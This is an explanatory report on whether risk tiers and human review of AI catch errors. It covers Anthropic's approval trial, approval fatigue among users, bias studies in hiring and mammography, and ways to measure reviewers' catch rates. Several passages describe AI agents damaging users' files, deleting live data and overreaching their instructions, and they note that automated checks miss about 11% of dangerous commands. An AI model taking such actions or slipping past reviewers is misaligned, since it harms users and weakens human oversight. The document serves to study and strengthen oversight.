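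Penalties remove the financial incentive to cheat only if the expected fine exceeds the saving. Suppose the high-risk tier would cost a startup €250,000 and authorities check 2% of companies. The fine would have to be over €12.5 million, which is more than the average startup in the German study had raised from investors. If authorities checked 20%, the fine would have to be over €1.25 million. The EU's high-risk duties for listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well its penalties will work. The US rules partly reward a low rating, because an agency must comply or stop if it admits a use is high-impact, but can carry on if it downgrades the use.

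### A test of reliability and honesty

Researchers could take a random sample of 1,000 uses from the federal lists and give each file to two trained raters. The raters would work independently, without knowing the official tier, and could ask the agency's staff questions. Their kappa would show how reliable the ratings are.

Comparing the blind raters' answers with the official tiers would test honesty. If agencies and blind raters made the same kinds of innocent mistakes, the official tier would be higher than the blind ratings about as often as it was lower. If it were lower than both blind ratings in 60 cases and higher than both in only 15, innocent mistakes would be unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers could test motive more directly by giving two groups of officials the same files and telling only one group which duties come with a high rating.

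Raters can also agree and all be wrong, for instance if they all use a matrix with the flaws Cox described. The researchers would therefore have to compare the tiers with later incidents. Suppose that each year 2% of the 445 high-impact uses and 0.5% of the other 3,166 caused a serious incident. That would make about 25 incidents a year, nine of them involving high-impact uses. If the tiers were unrelated to harm, only about three of the 25 would be expected to involve high-impact uses, so nine would be good evidence that the tiers predict harm. Collecting enough incidents would probably take several years, because nearly 60% of the uses whose status is known are still pilots or at an earlier stage.

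But a simple count of incidents could mislead. Good oversight prevents incidents in the top tier, which makes those uses look safer than they are. Incidents in the bottom tier may go unrecorded because nobody is watching. The researchers would need to count the errors that reviewers stopped as well as those that got through, and they would need to check a random sample of low-tier outputs themselves.

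## Do human reviewers catch the errors assigned to them?

Under all three views of risk rating, a high-risk tier protects people only if reviewers catch the errors assigned to them. When an organisation rates the stakes first, it sends dangerous actions to a reviewer, who still has to notice what is wrong with them. When the rating takes the human's role into account, an inattentive reviewer makes the rating wrong. Rating each action as an agent takes it also achieves little if the user approves the dangerous ones without reading them.

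### A trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a direct measurement of this for AI agents in August 2026, with its announcement about auto mode in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and approved or refused the agent's actions one at a time. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

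The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most human approvals, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The remaining combinations follow from these figures:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
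| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. A human reviewer placed behind an automated check may therefore catch a smaller share of what gets through than the reviewer's usual catch rate would suggest.

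Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Auto mode's catch rate stayed level. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it may reflect which testers reached 50 requests. Those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to get that far, and they may have been careless from the start.

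At 15%, the construction company's clerk cost more than the prevented frauds would have, and even the overall figure of 13.6% is slightly lower.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take individual actions. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a request to run a command arrives in the middle of the work and may take technical knowledge to judge. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they notice danger.

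Many users have stopped reviewing some or all actions. By June 2026, 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a short command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because they leave out sessions that go well.

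Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level.

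This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also leave out how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. The grader could also have made mistakes, particularly about what the user had meant to allow.

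### How far the trial generalises

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product that did better and had a commercial reason to make it the default. The trial also measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

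On his blog the day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

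*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found a much higher catch rate. When the agent asked people about each action, they approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond their instructions (40.3%), so they caught about 60%. The two studies used different tasks and different dangerous actions, and nobody has isolated the reason for the gap. It at least shows that people can catch more than 13.6%, and that an organisation cannot assume its own reviewers will match another study's catch rate.

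Field data support the idea that attention declines with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents submitted to popular software projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had assessed at least ten submissions, and some had done so over nearly six months. As they gained experience, they approved more and scrutinised less. However, the agents may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which submissions they could trust. Only checking the approved code for errors could distinguish these explanations from declining attention.

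### Biased advice in hiring and lending

A dangerous command is at least visible on the screen. Discrimination is harder to catch, because each biased decision can look reasonable by itself.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discrimination in AI-supported decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed adding task or decided how much of a loan's proceeds to return. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

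One group decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third received advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and they followed neither closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, those advised by the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

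The professionals often disagreed with the AI, but they partly used their overrides to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred, and they did not correct the AI's bias against women. An auditor who looked only at how often they overrode the AI would have thought this oversight was working well.

The payments gave participants a reason to accept discrimination, since most would have earned more by always following either AI. Many jobs create a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for moving from reliance on individual overseers to a wider system that monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers feedback on their own biases.

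In the US study *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 jobs, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper. Each scenario had five candidates. Two were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth was an unqualified candidate included to hide the purpose of the study. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview. A simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, and the researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models.

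Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was biased, they tended to prefer the same group it did, and they followed severely biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant were still influenced in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against common stereotypes about race and status.

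Recruiters might do better than the study's participants, who came from an online panel and were not filling real jobs, although prior hiring experience made no clear difference. More importantly, the task gave participants little chance of catching moderate bias, because every recommended candidate was qualified and a single shortlist that favours white men does not prove bias. Someone comparing 500 shortlists could easily see the pattern. Employers still rely heavily on the individual reviewer. In a survey cited by University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

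### Radiologists given wrong advice

Medical images have a correct answer, so researchers can measure more precisely how people respond to a wrong suggestion. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

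| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI had labelled them wrongly. When the AI's suggestions were correct, all three experience groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would not learn which of them could catch the AI's mistakes.

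A later experiment tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% and they spent less time looking at the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

These results are compatible with the Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists who could see an AI's score found more cancers. Suppose a radiologist finds 75% of cancers when working alone, 85% of those the AI correctly flags, and 39% of those it wrongly clears. Using the AI then increases the number of cancers found unless it wrongly clears more than about 22% of them. Automation bias makes the AI's mistakes more harmful, but a sufficiently accurate AI can still leave patients better off. However, the radiologist catches far fewer of those mistakes than one would expect from the 75%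 detection rate.

### When people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combstates results from many experiments, since any single one may be unusual. It analyses 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to human-in-the-loop oversight.

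They expressed each result as an effect size, *g*:

*g* = (average performance of the combination − average performance of the comparison group) / standard deviation

An effect size (*g*) of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended strongly on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

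One of the experiments shows the difference clearly. It used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In 1,000 cases of either task, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes. On the bird task, people reduced this to 100, so they must have corrected at least 170. On the hotel review task, the number rose to 310. If people corrected 50 of the AI's mistakes, for example, they must have changed 90 of its correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

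This complicates risk-based oversight. Organisations often adopt AI for a task because it does the task better than their staff, so the reviewer is, on average, a worse judge than the AI.

But average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overrides eight good decisions at a cost of $100 each and stops one bad decision that would have cost $10,000. There are now seven more mistakes, but the total loss is $9,200 lower. A tier system is supposed to direct reviewers towards cases like this, but most of the experiments did not test whether it does.

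An update suggests that the pattern persists with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, which barely overlapped with the earlier set. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few studies measured the AI by itself. Results tended to be better when people and AI did separate parts of the task, though the studies differed in many other ways that could explain this.

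### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such results undermine the laws that depend on human review. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

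Green considers each approach inadequate. An agency can avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion doesn't help if people use it badly. For example, US judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, leading to more detention. Meaningful review usually requires that reviewers can override the system, understand it and consider all the evidence. Reviewers often have the power to override, but explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

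Reviewers struggle partly because the job itself is hard. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials, then ask the same officials to judge the predictions. Green thinks judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one unaided.

Green also argues that laws written on the assumption that review works give the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to introduce a system it could not otherwise justify. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's prediction of reoffending because they could exercise discretion. It also upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the program cannot improve sentences if it must not change them.

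Human review can also move blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, representatives of the three companies behind the technology blamed the operators. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective probably did a poor job, but was not the one who decided to buy the system.

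Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify using it for a given decision and provide evidence that the proposed human review works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency must then publish the justification and obtain approval through a democratic process. Without this evidence, it should not use the algorithm. On this view, Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision at the higher impact levels would not be enough, because a department can meet it without measuring which errors the human catches.

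Some evidence counts against Green's position. Green cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the bird experiment, people were also able to correct a machine. Green accepts that better methods might improve human review but says it is an open question by how much. A claimant's right to be heard by a person could also justify a hearing that catches few errors, but it would not justify counting the hearing as protection against them.

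### Measuring the catch rate

An organisation can get the kind of evidence Green asks for by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer stops. Anthropic's trial and the mammography study both did this, so the method works as a measurement.

The construction company's clerk must stop at least half of the frauds to bring the loss within the company's limit. If the company plants one false change of bank details each working day for ten weeks and the clerk stops 33 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 66%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 78%, which is just enough to show that the clerk meets the requirement. With ten planted errors and seven catches, the interval would run from about 40% to 90%.

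The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A clerk who catches every misspelled company name may still miss a careful forgery. Planting too many errors can distort the result, because a clerk who expects a fake every hour will look harder than one who sees a real fraud twice a year.

The company should count wrongly refused payments too. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to distinguish faulty outputs from sound ones. Researchers commonly summarise performance in such tasks as:

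*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Someone who refuses at random scores 0, however often they refuse, and a higher score means the person is better at telling bad from good.

The experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* shows why both rates matter. Participants saw approval requests for AI agents, and whether each request was safe depended on what the agent had done earlier.

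| | Ordinary request | Request that sets out the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 91 of 120 (75.8%) |
| Legitimate requests refused | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) |
| *d′* | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Participants became more cautious, but the rise in *d′* indicates that they also became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from having more information. People who saw the same facts as a plain log of events refused 81 unsafe requests, and the difference between 81 and 91 could be due to chance. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. In ordinary use, with perhaps one unsafe request in 1,000, refusing 14% of legitimate requests would mean about 140 needless refusals for each unsafe request.

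Planted errors are less useful where people dispute the right answer. A reviewer who approves a false bank account has clearly made a mistake, but two reasonable recruiters may disagree about who should make a shortlist. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that overseers under the EU law must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy, and that they might not share the provider's idea of fairness. It concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. An employer could still test whether hiring reviewers' choices change when it reverses the AI's recommendations.

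IMDA recommends tracking override rates and response times, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Software can record these figures automatically, but they are more useful for identifying possible problems than for confirming them. Five seconds is too little time to read a ten-page file, but a ten-minute response doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, since they may have been away from their desk. The Commission's experiment also shows that reviewers can override frequently and still provide poor oversight.

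### Ways to improve it

The most common proposal is to send reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that routine requests use up attention needed for dangerous ones, so a system that asks reviewers about 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks about five. It shows that safety can peak when the system asks about far fewer than all of its actions.

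To apply the rates from Anthropic's trial, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A person who reviews all 1,000 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones will stop one every two days. If a program selects 50 actions for review, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the person catches 17% of those eight, they will stop nearly three every two days. Reviewing fewer actions helps, but at these rates the person still misses most of the dangerous ones.

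The trial provides only indirect support, because it compared earlier and later requests within sessions, not teams with heavy and light workloads. Who chooses the cases for review also matters. In the experiment on agents that exceeded their instructions, one group wrote its own rules for what the agent could do without asking. In an early sample of 94 participants, the share of overreach this group blocked was 25 percentage points lower than among people whom the agent asked every time. Their rules apparently let through actions they would have refused if asked.

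Asking reviewers to make their own judgement first has more direct support. A loan officer would read the application and record a decision before seeing the program's score. If the two differ, the officer has a reason to look again instead of just confirming the score. Green cites experiments in which prompting people to decide first improved the decisions they made with an algorithm. But the officer can still defer to the score afterwards, and has to read every file in full. A lender could do this for the refusals in its top tier, but a recruiter with 1,000 applications probably could not.

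An automated check can also screen actions before a person reviews them. In Anthropic's trial, its check did far better than people on the same commands, but the trial did not test people who reviewed only the commands that the check had flagged. This arrangement would spare reviewers most routine requests and could use their judgement where the check is unsure or too cautious. They would not see the 11% of dangerous commands that the check allowed, so someone would still have to sample the actions it approved.
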